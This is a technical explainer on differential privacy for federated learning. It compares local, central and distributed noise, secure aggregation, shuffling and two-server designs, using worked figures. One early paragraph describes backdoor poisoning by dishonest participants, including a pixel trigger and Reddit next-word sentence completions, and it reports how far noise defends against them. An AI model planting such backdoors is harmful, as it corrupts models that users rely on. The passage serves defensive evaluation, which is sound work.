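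Neither kind of noise stopped property inference, where the attacker looks for a pattern across a participant's data. Between 5 and 30 participants trained a model to classify faces by gender, while the attacker tried to infer race from a participant's updates. Local noise at ε = 10.7 had no significant effect on the attack, since hiding any one photograph does not hide what most of them have in common. Central noise could in theory hide the pattern, but at ε = 4.7 the model was right only 57% of the time. At ε = 8.1 its accuracy was 83%, but the attack's score fell only from 87% to 85%. With thousands of phones, central DP would reduce accuracy much less. Protecting single records would still expose an owner's first language or religion if it showed in most of their messages.

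Noise also weakens attacks by dishonest participants. In a simulation with 2,400 participants, one attacker per round trained a digit recogniser to read any image with a white pixel in one corner as a zero. This backdoor worked 88% of the time without a defence, 10% with local noise and 6% with central noise, both at ε = 3. The model's normal accuracy fell from 92% to 62% with local noise and 78% with central noise. The defence was weaker on a next-word model for 51,548 Reddit users. Backdoors that completed sentences such as "people in London are aggressive" still worked 43% to 55% of the time with local noise and 39% to 50% with central noise. When the attackers skipped the local noise and everyone else added it, the backdoor became more effective than with no defence.

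### Hospitals and other institutions

Protecting single records makes more sense when each client is an institution, because patients, for example, already trust their hospital with their files. Lowy and Razaviyayn (2021), in *Private Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server*, worked out how accurate training can be when each of N institutions holds n records and adds noise to everything it sends. The table compares their result with the central and local models, leaving out constants and logarithms. The last column assumes 100 hospitals with 10,000 patients each, a model with 1,000 weights and ε = 1.

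| Whom the patients trust | Error beyond that of the best possible model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The server | 1/√(nN) + √d/(εnN) | 0.0010 |
| Only their own hospital | 1/√(nN) + √d/(εn√N) | 0.0013 |
| Nobody | √d/(ε√(nN)) | 0.032 |

The term 1/√(nN) is the ordinary error from having limited data. When d is smaller than about nε², this error is larger than the error from the hospitals' noise, so privacy adds almost no error. The example meets this condition, since d is 1,000 and nε² is 10,000. For a phone with 500 messages and a model of a million weights, d is 2,000 times larger than nε² at ε = 1, even though the guarantee covers only one message.

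These formulas apply to convex problems, such as logistic regression, where training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Lowy and Razaviyayn leave neural networks as an open question. Their experiments used small models, including one trained across 25 simulated institutions to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. On that task, their private method beat non-private federated averaging once ε reached about 12.

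### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has refined local training, but a small ε that covers all the data on a phone remains impractical. Several new methods still protect only single records. *Local Differential Privacy for Federated Learning with Fixed Memory Usage* (2025) builds on clipping each example's gradient at the client. *Federated Learning with Enhanced Privacy via Model Splitting and Random Client Participation* (2025) gives its local ε for one data sample in one round, so a client's total ε grows with each round it joins.

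*Taming Noise-Induced Prototype Degradation for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning* (2026) also protects individual training examples, but sets one ε for the whole run. The noise each client needs then grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so a 400-round run needs noise 20 times as large as a single-round run.

*Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) instead adapts the noise to each layer of the network. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.2, this improved the accuracy of ResNet-18, an image network, by 33% over uniform noise. On the harder CIFAR-100 images, the average improvement for a smaller network was 499%, so the comparison methods must have had very low accuracy.

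An ε of 0.2 can hardly cover a phone's whole update to a network as large as ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights. At that ε, even the best version of PrivUnit has a squared error of about 1.7 billion for an update of length 1, so the server would have to average reports from about 1.7 billion phones to bring the noise down to the length of one update.

Companies' choices fit these results. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) cites the collection of usage statistics at Google, Apple and Microsoft as its example of local DP in wide use. For training, it uses distributed DP, where each phone adds only a small share of the noise and a cryptographic protocol hides individual updates from the server.

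## How large numbers of clients offset local noise, and where they do not

Each phone adds its noise independently, so the errors partly cancel when the server adds up the reports. A company with a hundred million users therefore gets far more accurate results from local DP than one with ten thousand. Having many users can make the noise unimportant when measuring common habits, but it helps much less with rare habits and model training.

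### Counting people

Bebensee uses the example of counting HIV-positive people. A curator who holds the true answers can add noise once, to the total. As Beimel, Nissim and Omri (2008) explain in *Distributed Private Data Analysis*, one person changes the count by at most one, so Laplace noise of scale 1/ε is enough. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 people, however many people the curator counts.

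Under local DP, each phone randomises its own answer, which adds a variance of 0.92 per person at ε = 1. The errors are independent, so their variances add up to 0.92n for n people, which gives a standard deviation of 0.96√n.

| People counted | Local error (people) | Local error as a share of everyone counted | Central error (people) | Local error divided by central error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
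| 10,000 | 96 | 0.96% | 1.4 | 68 |
| 1 million | 960 | 0.096% | 1.4 | 680 |
| 100 million | 9,600 | 0.0096% | 1.4 | 6,800 |

With a hundred times as many people, the local error falls to a tenth as a share of the total. In absolute terms it grows tenfold, while the central error stays the same. A company that wants to know whether most users prefer a dark screen can ignore an error of a hundredth of a percentage point. But an error of 960 is too large for a health service that has to order medicine for 3,000 patients in a population of a million.

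### Estimating how common a habit is

A company often wants to know how common a habit is among all its users, including those who didn't answer. Even exact answers from a sample leave some error in the estimate. If a share p of users have the habit, each exact answer has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half of them do. Local noise at ε = 1 raises this to 1.17, or 4.7 times as much, so a million noised answers give about the same precision as 214,000 exact ones.

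Central noise hardly matters with a million answers, because the curator adds a variance of only 2 to a sampling variance of 250,000. *Federated Learning of Quantile Inference under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which the error from central DP typically shrinks as 1/n and the error from local DP only as 1/√n. Sampling error also shrinks as 1/√n, so collecting more data never makes the local noise negligible by comparison. The loss stays at a fixed factor, which a company can absorb if it has five times as many phones as it would otherwise need.

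The factor is much larger for rare habits. If one person in a thousand has the habit, an exact answer has a variance of only 0.001, but the phone's noise still adds 0.92, because the phone has to hide a "no" as well as it hides a "yes".

| Share of people with the habit | Noised answers worth one exact answer, ε = 1 | Noised answers worth one exact answer, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
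| 1 in 100 | 94 | 2.9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 920 | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,200 | 190 |

A company may only want to detect that a habit exists. Suppose it requires the expected number of people with the habit to be five times the standard deviation of the noise in the total. If a share f of people have the habit and each phone adds noise with variance v, the company needs n = 25v/f² phones.

| Share of people with the habit | Phones needed, local ε = 1 | Phones needed, local ε = 4 | Phones needed, central ε = 1 |
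|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 230,000 | 4,800 | 710 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23 million | 480,000 | 7,100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.3 billion | 48 million | 71,000 |

The central column makes the curator's results look slightly better than they should, because Laplace noise is far from zero more often than Gaussian noise is. For the same false alarm rate, the curator would need about twice as many phones.

To measure a habit that is ten times rarer with the same relative accuracy, a server needs ten times as many phones under central DP and a hundred times as many under local DP. Edmonds, Nikolov and Ullman (2019), in *The Power of Factorization Mechanisms in Local and Central Differential Privacy*, find the same difference for sets of questions about one dataset. The number of people needed for an error of α grows in proportion to 1/α² under local DP and, once α is small enough, to 1/α under central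 DP.

### The same noise read two ways

Suppose each of 10,000 phones clips its update to length C and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10.6C to every weight. The standard formula, which Zhang, Nakada and Zhang quote, sets the standard deviation at

Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

where Δ is the greatest possible distance between two inputs. Two clipped updates can be 2C apart. With δ = 10⁻⁶ the square root is 5.3, so noise of 10.6C gives each message a local ε of 1. (The formula leaves some margin. An exact calculation gives the figure of 8.4 used in the previous section.)

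An analyst might see only the sum of the 10,000 messages. Replacing one phone's data still moves the sum by at most 2C, but the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 10.6C × √10,000, or 1,060C. The same formula then gives ε = 0.01, which matches the hundredfold difference between the two observers that Cyffers calculated for 10,000 phones.

If only the sum needed a guarantee of ε = 1, total noise of 10.6C would be enough, and each phone could add 0.106C. But each message would then have a guarantee of only ε ≈ 280 against a server that read it. Local DP at ε = 1 adds a hundred times more noise to the sum than central DP at ε = 1 requires, which makes the sum less accurate.

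Lowy and Razaviyayn use shuffling to prove a limit on the accuracy of local DP. If N clients each send messages with a budget of ε₀, and a shuffler hides who sent which, the result satisfies central DP with a budget of roughly ε₀/√N. The clients' scheme therefore can't be more accurate than the best central scheme with that smaller budget. For example, the error in averaging N numbers between 0 and 1 is about 1/(Nε) under central DP with budget ε. Replacing ε with ε₀/√N gives 1/(ε₀√N), which is the local error.

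### How many phones training would need

For updates of length at most 1 in a model with d weights, the noise gives the average of n updates a squared error of about

d/(n²ε²) under central DP, and
d/(n · min(ε, ε²)) under local DP,

leaving out constants and logarithms. Asi, Feldman and colleagues (2024), in *Private Vector Mean Estimation in the Shuffle Model*, give the central error of a sum as d/ε², and dividing by n² gives the error of the average. The local figure is the error of one PrivUnit report divided by n. At ε = 1 the local error is n times as large as the central one.

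*Private Federated Learning with Autotuned Compression* (2023) proves a lower bound that matches the central figure up to constants. When a cohort is so small that the noise would be larger than the average update, the server can do no better than leave the model unchanged in that round.

At equal noise multipliers, the average from a central cohort of n phones has noise of σC/n. If m phones each add noise of σC themselves, their average has noise of σC/√m, so matching the central cohort takes m = n² phones. Google's Gboard models use 6,500 phones per round, and the local equivalent would need about 42 million in every round. That is more than the entire population for any of these models, which Xu and colleagues estimate at 0.8 to 16.6 million.

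PrivUnit adds much less noise than the Gaussian method, so the comparison is less one-sided. For a model with a million weights, averaging over 6,500 phones with a noise multiplier of 7 gives a squared error of 1.16. The table shows how many phones would have to send PrivUnit reports to match this error.

| Local ε per phone per round | Squared error of one report | Phones needed per round |
|---|---|---|
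| 1 | 6.3 million | 5.4 million |
| 10 | 94,000 | 81,000 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 860 |

At ε = 1, a round would use a third of the largest Gboard population. Over 2,000 rounds, each phone would take part about 650 times, and its total privacy budget would reach 650. With ε = 500, fewer than a thousand phones are enough. Apple's 2018 experiments could train models with at most 200 users per round because their very large ε made up for the small cohort.

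These comparisons cover one round at a time and leave out the noise cancellation described earlier for central training. Under local DP the server doesn't know what noise the phones drew, and a phone can cancel its own noise only if it takes part again. To match cancellation over 2,000 rounds in which each phone takes part once, a local cohort would have to grow by a further factor of about 44.

### Why better methods cannot close the gap

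These figures come from particular methods, but several proofs show that other methods cannot do much better while the server can read each phone's messages. For a yes-or-no count with a small ε, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Take two populations of n people. In one, half the people have a habit. In the other, the share is higher by α.
2. Local DP limits how much a person's answer can affect the report. Moving from one population to the other therefore changes the probability of any given report by at most a fraction of about αε.
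3. The evidence that one report gives about which population it came from is proportional to the square of that fraction, α²ε². With n reports the total is nα²ε².
4. The server can tell the populations apart only if this total is about 1 or more, so α must be at least about 1/(ε√n).
5. A difference of α in the share is a difference of αn in the count. The server therefore can't reliably detect differences smaller than about √n/ε people.

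A curator sees the true count, so the limit doesn't apply.

Beimel and colleagues proved the √n/ε bound for protocols in which each person sends one message, and ruled out an error much below √n for protocols with only a few rounds of questions. Chan, Shi and Song (2012), in *Optimal Lower Bound for Differentially Private Multi-Party Aggregation*, removed the restriction on rounds, so a server that keeps asking follow-up questions does no better.

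Beimel and colleagues also showed that encryption can avoid the √n limit, which applies when the server can read individual messages. In their protocol, participants encrypt their noised answers with a scheme that only all of them together can decrypt. They decrypt only the sum, and the error falls to about (log n)/ε.

#### Many features per person

The loss is larger when each person's data has many parts. Duchi and Rogers (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Locally Private Estimation via Communication Complexity*, consider people who each have yes-or-no answers to d questions. Without privacy, the total squared error of the d estimated shares is about d/n. Under local DP it is at least a constant times

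d²/(n · min(ε, ε²)),

so privacy reduces the effective sample from n people to about n · min(ε, ε², d)/d. If ten million people answer 1,000 questions at ε = 1, their reports are worth about 10,000 exact ones. At ε = 8 they are worth about 80,000.

Duchi and Rogers derive this from the limit of roughly ε bits per person mentioned in the previous section, since a full set of answers takes d bits. The bound holds for every ε and any amount of interaction between the server and the clients, and the common relaxations of differential privacy don't improve it by more than a constant factor. It also applies to logistic regression.

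*Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for training over several rounds. Privacy reduces how much each client's sample contributes, and the paper's algorithms come within a logarithmic factor of its lower bound.

The smallest Gboard models have 2.4 million weights. If the Duchi–Rogers rule applied to them, 16.6 million phones reporting once each at ε = 1 would provide about as much information as seven phones reporting without noise, give or take a constant factor. But the proof assumes that the d quantities are independent, and Duchi and Rogers note that faster learning is possible when they are correlated. The weights of a neural network probably are correlated, so seven may be too low, though we can't tell from the theorem by how much.

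Counting emoji avoids this loss because each person reports only one favourite. With one-hot encoding, the variance per person is 3.9 at ε = 1 whether the list has 100 emoji or 2,600.

#### Finding the one feature that stands out

The gap widens further when the server has to search through many features. Suppose people have d yes-or-no features, all evenly split except one, which leans slightly towards yes or no. A curator can find it with a number of people that grows only with the logarithm of d. Ullman (2018), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Locally Differentially Private Selection*, proves that if each person sends one ε-private message, succeeding even a third of the time takes at least

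d · log₂(2d) / (6α²(e^ε − 1)²)

people, where α measures how far the feature leans. With 10,000 features, α = 0.01 and ε = 1, this is 81 million people. A curator would need on the order of 100,000. The phones have to spread their budget over all 10,000 features because nobody knows in advance which one matters. A curator can look at all of them and spend the budget on announcing the winner.

Questions about combinations of features also require many people. Edmonds and colleagues study correlations among every group of up to w features out of d, and show that the number of people needed grows at least in proportion to (d/w)^w, which is about 37,000 for groups of up to three among 100 features. Estimating the distribution of a single number, such as daily minutes of phone use, requires far fewer people. The number needed grows with somewhere between the square and the cube of the logarithm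 of the number of possible values.

#### Parity functions

For some learning problems, no realistic number of phones can offset local noise. One example is learning a parity function, which has a hidden list of features and labels each person by whether they have an odd or even number of the features on the list. Each exact record and its label give one equation, so if there are d features in total, slightly more than d records usually determine the list. A curator can learn the function privately with a number of people that grows roughly in proportion to d.

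Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues (2008) prove in *What Can We Learn Privately?* that local algorithms can learn only what "statistical query" algorithms can, which work from approximate averages over the population instead of individual records. Such averages give almost no help with parity, where the label records whether a person has an odd number of the features on a secret list. When the features are evenly split and independent, any wrong guess at the list predicts the label correctly exactly half the time, even if it is wrong by only one feature. A wrong guess therefore gives no clue to the right list, and with 30 features there are about a billion possible lists. As a result, the number of people that local algorithms need grows exponentially with the number of features.

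The proof that parity requires exponentially many people covers protocols in which people report one after another and each reports only once. *Exponential Separations in Local Differential Privacy* (2019) shows that, for some problems, repeated exchanges with the same people can exponentially reduce the number of people needed. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that such exchanges would not help with parity.

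The parity result probably matters little for keyboards. Federated averaging learns from averages of updates, so it is close to a statistical query algorithm and would fail to learn a parity function even without added noise. The loss that matters for keyboard models is the factor of d in the Duchi–Rogers bound.

### Asking each phone only once

Besides averaging out noise, a large population lets an operator use each phone less often. Suppose a company has 100 million phones, 100 yes-or-no questions and a total budget of ε = 1 per phone. If every phone answers every question, each answer gets a budget of 0.01, and each estimate has a standard error of about one percentage point. If the company instead splits the phones into 100 groups of a million and asks each group one question at ε = 1, the total budget per phone is the same, but the standard error falls to about 0.1 points, including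 sampling error.

Asking each phone only once prevents the server from averaging away the noise in repeated answers, so the company doesn't need stored answers like Google's or a promise like Apple's to delete the links between reports. But it has to keep track of which phones it has already asked, or rely on the phones to do so.

Central training also benefits from a large population. A run of 2,000 rounds with 6,500 phones per round needs 13 million participations, so in principle no phone in Gboard's Brazilian population of 16.6 million would have to take part more than once. Local training at ε = 1 with PrivUnit would need about 11 billion participations, and no population is large enough to supply that many without repeats.

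### Small groups and large models

A company's total number of users doesn't reduce the noise in estimates about a small group within it. If the 830,000 phones in Gboard's Portuguese population each answer one yes-or-no question at ε = 1, the estimated number of yes answers has a standard error of about 870. A new slang word would need about 4,400 users in that population to stand out by five standard errors, however many people use Gboard in Brazil.

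Membership of the group may itself be the secret, as with people who have a certain disease. The company then can't restrict the question to that group, and every phone that answers adds noise. If 30,000 people have the disease, they would show up clearly among a million phones, where five standard deviations of the noise is 4,800 people. Among 100 million phones, five standard deviations is 48,000 people, and the same 30,000 would be too few to stand out. More phones make the estimate worse here because they add noise without adding patients. Central noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 people in both cases.

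Larger models have a similar effect, because every additional weight needs noise. At ε = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the noise in the average for a model with d weights shrinks to the length of one update when the cohort has √d phones under central privacy or d phones under local privacy. To reach that level, a model with a million weights needs 1,000 phones under central privacy or a million under local privacy. A model with a billion weights needs about 32,000 or a billion, and PrivUnit's actual error raises the local figure to 6.3 billion phones in every round.

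## Secure aggregation, shuffling and split servers

Local DP needs so many phones because it is designed for a server that can read every message. If the server sees only a total, or only a set of anonymous reports, each phone can add far less noise. Engineers arrange this with encryption, with relays that strip out the senders' identities, or by splitting each message between two servers. Users no longer have to trust one curator with everything, but they still rely on a narrower assumption, such as that two organisations will not pool their records.

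### Masks that cancel in the sum

Secure aggregation lets a server add up the phones' updates without reading any of them. Suppose phones A, B and C hold the values 5, 8 and 3 for one weight, and arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 99 + 2 = 1. Each pair of phones agrees on a random number that the server doesn't know: 62 for A and B, 27 for A and C, and 81 for B and C. In each pair, the phone that comes first alphabetically adds the number to its value, and the other subtracts it.

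| Phone | Value | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 62 + 27 | 94 |
| B | 8 | − 62 + 81 | 27 |
| C | 3 | − 27 − 81 | 95 |

The messages add up to 216, which wraps around to 16, the true total. A single message reveals nothing, because A would be equally likely to send 94 whatever its value was.

The phones communicate only through the server, which they use to exchange public keys. Each pair of phones combines its keys into a secret that only those two can compute. Both phones use that secret to generate the same list of masks, one for every weight in the model.

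If C loses its connection before sending its message, the server is left with 94 + 27, which wraps around to 21 instead of 13. At the start, each phone therefore splits its secret key into pieces and gives one to each of the others, so that any large enough group can rebuild the key. The remaining phones send the server their pieces of C's key, which it uses to remove C's masks.

But if C is only slow, the server could rebuild C's key and then unmask its late message. Each phone therefore adds a second mask and gives the other phones pieces of that too. The other phones reveal either a phone's key or its second mask, never both.

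In Google's original protocol, each phone's work grew in proportion to the cohort size. *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* (Hartmann and Kairouz, 2023) reports that in a newer version this work grows only with the logarithm of the cohort size, which made larger rounds possible. The server also automatically adjusts how long it waits for slow phones.

Secure aggregation is not differentially private by itself, because the server receives the exact total. If the server already has every person's contribution but one, it can subtract them from the total to recover the last one.

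### A share of the noise from each phone

In distributed DP, the phones add noise before they add the masks. The variances of independent noise add up, so if the total needs noise with standard deviation σC, each of n phones adds noise with standard deviation σC/√n. With the settings of the Gboard models, σ = 7 and n = 6,500, each phone adds noise with standard deviation 0.087C to every weight. The total then has noise with standard deviation 7C, the same as if a trusted server had added it.

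As in the earlier example with 10,000 phones, a message with so little noise has an ε in the hundreds against a server that can read it, so protection against the server depends almost entirely on the masks.

Masks work perfectly only on a finite set of values, like the whole numbers from 0 to 99 in the example. A phone that uses them has to turn its update into whole numbers, and its noise has to consist of whole numbers too:

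1. The phone clips its update and multiplies every weight by a scale factor.
2. It applies a random rotation that the server can later reverse. This spreads the update evenly over the weights, so that no single weight gets too large.
3. It rounds each weight at random to one of the two nearest whole numbers.
4. It adds whole-number noise and then the masks.
5. The server adds up the messages and reverses the rotation and the scaling.

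Rounding can make an update much longer. If each of a million weights changes by 0.001, the update is a vector of length 1. Random rounding to whole numbers turns about 1,000 of these changes into 1 and the rest into 0, which raises the length to about 32. In the worst case, all of them round up and the length becomes 1,000. A longer vector needs more noise for the same privacy guarantee, so a coarse scale either weakens the guarantee or requires more noise. With a fine scale, the total may exceed the range of the arithmetic and wrap around. Google developed a way to tune the scale automatically during training.

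The noise usually follows a discrete Gaussian or a Skellam distribution. The discrete Gaussian is a bell curve restricted to whole numbers. The sum of several discrete Gaussians is not exactly a discrete Gaussian, so the privacy proof has to allow for a small discrepancy. The Skellam distribution describes the difference between two Poisson random counts. A sum of Skellam variables is also Skellam, so the total noise has a known distribution however many phones take part.

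### Smart Text Selection

Google first used distributed DP in production for Smart Text Selection, an Android feature that expands a text selection to what it predicts the user wants. Hartmann and Kairouz describe it as the first federated system with a formal guarantee for all user data against an honest-but-curious server. The guarantee covered both the model updates and the measurements of training quality that phones sent with them.

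In benchmark tests and in production, the method matched the accuracy of central DP when each weight took up 12 bits, which allows 4,096 values, so the rounding and the masks caused almost no loss of accuracy. At that size, the update for a million weights takes 1.5 megabytes, compared with 4 megabytes in the usual 32-bit format.

The privacy guarantee was weak because Google chose the amount of noise to preserve the model's quality, which gave an ε in the hundreds. Hartmann and Kairouz call the guarantee relatively weak but argue that a finite ε can be improved over time and that even a large one can make training data much harder to reconstruct. Tests with planted canaries also showed less memorization. But an ε in the hundreds doesn't rule out someone confirming a suspected fact about a user from the noised totals. Distributed DP removes the need to show the server individual updates,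 but it doesn't reduce the noise that a small ε requires.

The method also makes it hard to use correlated noise, which gave the centrally trained Gboard models their smaller budgets. As with local DP, the server doesn't have last round's noise, so it can't cancel it. Talwar and colleagues, the Apple team behind a two-server design described below, leave the secure use of correlated noise to future work. When Google combined secure aggregation with correlated noise in Gboard, the server added the noise and therefore had access to the exact total of each round.

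### Missing phones, fake phones and false keys

When a phone drops out, its share of the noise is missing from the total. If 10% of a cohort drops out, the variance of the noise falls by 10%, and a noise multiplier of 7 falls to 6.6. Talwar and colleagues avoid a shortfall by making each phone's share large enough that the smallest cohort the protocol accepts still adds the required noise. Larger cohorts add more noise than necessary, and if the cohort is smaller than the minimum, nobody learns the total.

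A malicious server can do far more damage by inventing clients. In a cohort of 6,500, it could run 6,499 fake phones that send zeros without noise. The total would then be one real update plus that phone's share of the noise, which hides almost nothing. Faking only half the cohort still halves the variance of the noise and doubles the privacy loss ρ.

The server could also attack the masks. The phones receive each other's public keys through the server, so it can replace those keys with its own and then compute every mask. Hartmann and Kairouz acknowledge both attacks.

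Users of this system therefore had to trust Google to run the protocol as described during training, but they didn't have to trust it to delete anything afterwards. If Google did so, an intruder or a court that later obtained the server's records would find masked messages and noised totals. This improves on central DP, but it offers little to a user who suspects Google itself of cheating.

### Protocols that need one message from each phone

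Masks that cancel in pairs require phones to stay online through several rounds of messages. Gascón and Raykova say this has limited the use of the two generations of secure aggregation that Google has deployed. In 2026 Google announced a protocol in which an ordinary phone sends a single message and can then go offline.

Secure aggregation can use a kind of encryption in which adding up the encrypted values also adds up the keys. A simplified version uses the public number 37 and arithmetic that wraps around at 100. A phone with value x and private key k sends x + 37k. Phone A, with value 5 and key 4, sends 53. Phone B, with value 8 and key 9, sends 41. The messages add up to 94 and the keys to 13. Since 37 × 13 wraps around to 81, the server gets 94 − 81 = 13, the total of the two values. The server needs only the total of the keys and never learns either phone's key. In the real scheme,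 the keys are long lists of numbers, and small random errors in each message make it infeasible to work the keys out.

The server needs a key to decrypt the total, and that key is divided among a small committee of phones so that no single phone can decrypt anything. Each phone serves only occasionally. As a second layer of defence, Google runs the protocol inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the server's processor. Google uses the system to measure how often warnings from SafetyCore, the Android service that detects unwanted content on the device, are right. This use only involves counting, and Google has not announced a model trained this way.

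Researchers disagree about how much work the committee should do. *DisAgg* (2026), which has a small committee of clients do the aggregation, compares several designs. Flamingo (2023) sets up the keys once for many training rounds and has a small group of phones help the server remove the masks. In Willow, the committee takes part in two rounds of setup and two of decryption, and a separate committee checks the server's work. *OPA* (2024) presents a protocol with no setup, in which even committee members send only one message per aggregation. The protocol can also check that the phones' inputs are valid, which Willow cannot do, according to *OPA*.

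Checking the server's work is a bottleneck in large cohorts. Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *WillowFold* that the committee's work in Willow, Flamingo and OPA grows in proportion to the number of clients. Their protocol gives the committee a short proof that the server added everything up correctly. With eight million clients, the proof is under 60 kilobytes, and a member can check it in less than a second, about 100,000 times faster than in Willow. The server stores 4 bytes per client instead of 1.5 kilobytes.

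Hafezi and colleagues also found a gap in Willow's security proof. An attacker might submit an encrypted value derived from a victim's, making the total depend on the victim's data in a way the proof did not cover. They close the gap by requiring a stronger type of proof from each client. Cryptographers at Google designed Willow, and it had already appeared at a leading conference, so the discovery is a reason to treat any new protocol of this kind with some caution.

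With one-shot protocols, users have to trust that enough committee members are honest and that they are real phones. A server that filled the committee with its own devices could assemble the whole key. Users also depend on whoever decides which phones count as genuine, which on Android is largely Google.

### Hiding one report among many

Shuffling lets the server read every report but hides who sent it. Each phone adds enough noise to satisfy local DP with a budget of ε₀, encrypts the report so that only the server can read it, and sends it to a separate party called the shuffler. The shuffler removes internet addresses and other identifiers, waits until it has n reports, and passes them to the server in random order.

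Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2020) explain simply in *Hiding Among the Clones* why shuffling strengthens the guarantee. Suppose the server knows everyone's data except Ana's and wants to find out whether her phone holds x or y. Local DP limits how much the probability of any given report can differ between two phones, so one can describe every other phone as behaving, with probability e^(−ε₀), exactly as Ana's would. Each of these "clones" is equally likely to act as if it held x or y.

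With a million phones and ε₀ = 4, there are about 18,300 clones. They divide between x and y like 18,300 coin tosses, so the number on each side typically varies by about 68. Ana's report adds one to one of the two counts, which is hard to notice. With a hundred times as many phones, the random variation is ten times as large, so Ana's report is ten times harder to detect. This is why the central ε falls roughly as 1/√n.

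The exact bound of Feldman and colleagues is

ε ≤ ln(1 + (e^ε₀ − 1)/(e^ε₀ + 1) · (8√(e^ε₀ · ln(4/δ))/√n + 8e^ε₀/n)),

provided that ε₀ is at most ln(n/(16 ln(2/δ))). For a million phones, ε₀ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the first fraction is 0.964 and the large bracket is 0.231. Their product is 0.223, and ln(1.223) gives ε = 0.20.

| Local ε₀ | Central ε with 1 million reports | Central ε with 100 million reports |
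|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 0.0024 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.022 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.16 |

For large ε₀, the bound grows with e^(ε₀/2). An earlier bound of the same generality grew with e^(3ε₀), which at ε₀ = 4 is about 163,000 instead of 7.4, so it would give no useful guarantee for a million phones at that budget. The closed formula is still somewhat pessimistic, and Feldman and colleagues provide software that computes tighter values. Using it, Talwar and colleagues find that 10,000 reports with ε₀ = 4 satisfy a central ε of 0.61 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, where the formula does not apply because its condition fails. Work on tightening the bounds continues, and *Decomposition-Based Optimal Bounds for Privacy Amplification via Shuffling* (2025) connects the clone argument with an older one known as the privacy blanket.

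The amplification disappears when ε₀ is too large for the number of phones. With a million phones and ε₀ = 14, the expected number of clones is less than one, which is too few to hide Ana's report.

Shuffling adds protection only as long as the shuffler and the server do not collude. If they do, users still have the local guarantee of ε₀, a fallback that central DP doesn't have. This guarantee is strong at ε₀ = 1, but at ε₀ = 8 it gives almost no protection against a server with a good guess. Apple's 2017 system mixed the reports on Apple's own server, so users had to trust Apple for the stronger guarantee that shuffling provides.

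### Why shuffling helps counts more than training

An operator can use shuffling to reduce noise by choosing a larger ε₀, since mixing each report with many others provides the rest of the privacy. The reduction is large for yes-or-no questions. With a million phones and a central ε of 1, each phone can use ε₀ = 8. The error in the count is then about 18 people, compared with 960 under local DP at ε = 1 and 1.4 with a trusted curator. A million phones are enough to detect a habit that one person in 10,000 has, while local DP at ε = 1 needs 2.3 billion.

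The error falls so quickly because a phone with ε₀ = 8 sends its true answer 99.97% of the time. For histograms, such as emoji counts, Feldman and colleagues obtain almost the best possible accuracy under both the local and the central model. With k possible answers, this can require an ε₀ as large as ln k, or about 8 for 2,600 emoji.

Updates benefit much less, because of the limit of roughly ε bits per phone described earlier. Raising ε₀ from 1 to 10 cuts the variance of a yes-or-no answer about 20,000-fold, but the squared error of a PrivUnit report on a million weights only 67-fold.

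Training rounds also have small cohorts. With 6,500 phones and δ = 10⁻⁶, the bound applies only up to an ε₀ of about 3.3. At ε₀ = 3, a round has a central ε of about 0.95. Each PrivUnit report has a squared error of 94,000 at ε₀ = 10 and more at ε₀ = 3, so the cohort's average has a squared error above 14 for updates of length at most 1. A trusted server with a noise multiplier of 7 gets a squared error of 1.16 at a roughly similar guarantee for the round.

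Talwar and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the clone paper, conclude that federated learning needs a protocol that reveals only the total of the reports. Shuffling remains useful there as a second layer of protection, because the total is always at least as private as the shuffled list of reports.

### Two servers and hidden participation

Apple's design, which Talwar and colleagues call samplable anonymous aggregation, splits each contribution between two servers. To share the value 7 in arithmetic that wraps around at 100, a phone picks a random number, say 62. It sends 62 to the first server, the leader, and 45 to the second, the helper, since 62 + 45 wraps around to 7. Either number alone is completely random. Each server adds up the numbers it receives from all the phones, and the two totals together give the sum of the original values. The idea comes from a system called Prio.

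A training round goes as follows:

1. The operator publishes a "recipe" that lists the task, the noise, the smallest acceptable cohort and the probability q of taking part.
2. Each phone tosses its own weighted coin and takes part with probability q.
3. A phone that takes part clips its update, adds its share of the noise, splits the result in two and encrypts each half for one server.
4. It sends both halves through a chain of relays that hide its address. It attaches an anonymous token showing that it is a genuine device and a proof that its contribution is valid.
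5. The servers check the proofs together and release their totals only if enough phones have contributed.

Each phone sends only one message, so a lost connection after that does no harm.

#### Hidden sampling

The coin toss allows amplification by sampling, described earlier for central training. Google's older system couldn't rely on this effect, partly because the server could identify which phones took part. In Apple's design, neither server can identify them. A phone that is busy or uncharged takes part less often than the protocol allows, which does not weaken its protection.

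Talwar and colleagues give an example with a noise multiplier of 5.1, a sampling rate of q = 0.02 and 2,500 rounds. With hidden sampling, ε is 0.8 at δ = 10⁻⁸. Without it, ε is above 100 if each phone is treated as taking part in every round, but they report about 8.3 if only the roughly 50 rounds a phone actually joins are counted. The fair comparison is with 8.3, so hidden sampling reduces ε about tenfold. That reduction still matters, because an ε of 0.8 limits what an attacker can infer and an ε of 8.3 hardly does.

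At q = 0.02, the saving also lets an operator train about 50 times as many models on the same phones for the same total budget, with no loss of accuracy. According to Talwar and colleagues, 1/q ranges from about 20 to 10,000 in reported deployments and is typically in the hundreds.

Hidden sampling needs many phones to be available at the same time. A cohort of 6,500 at q = 0.02 requires about 325,000 available phones per round. A language with few speakers may not have that many, in which case correlated noise added by a trusted server could give a better formal guarantee.

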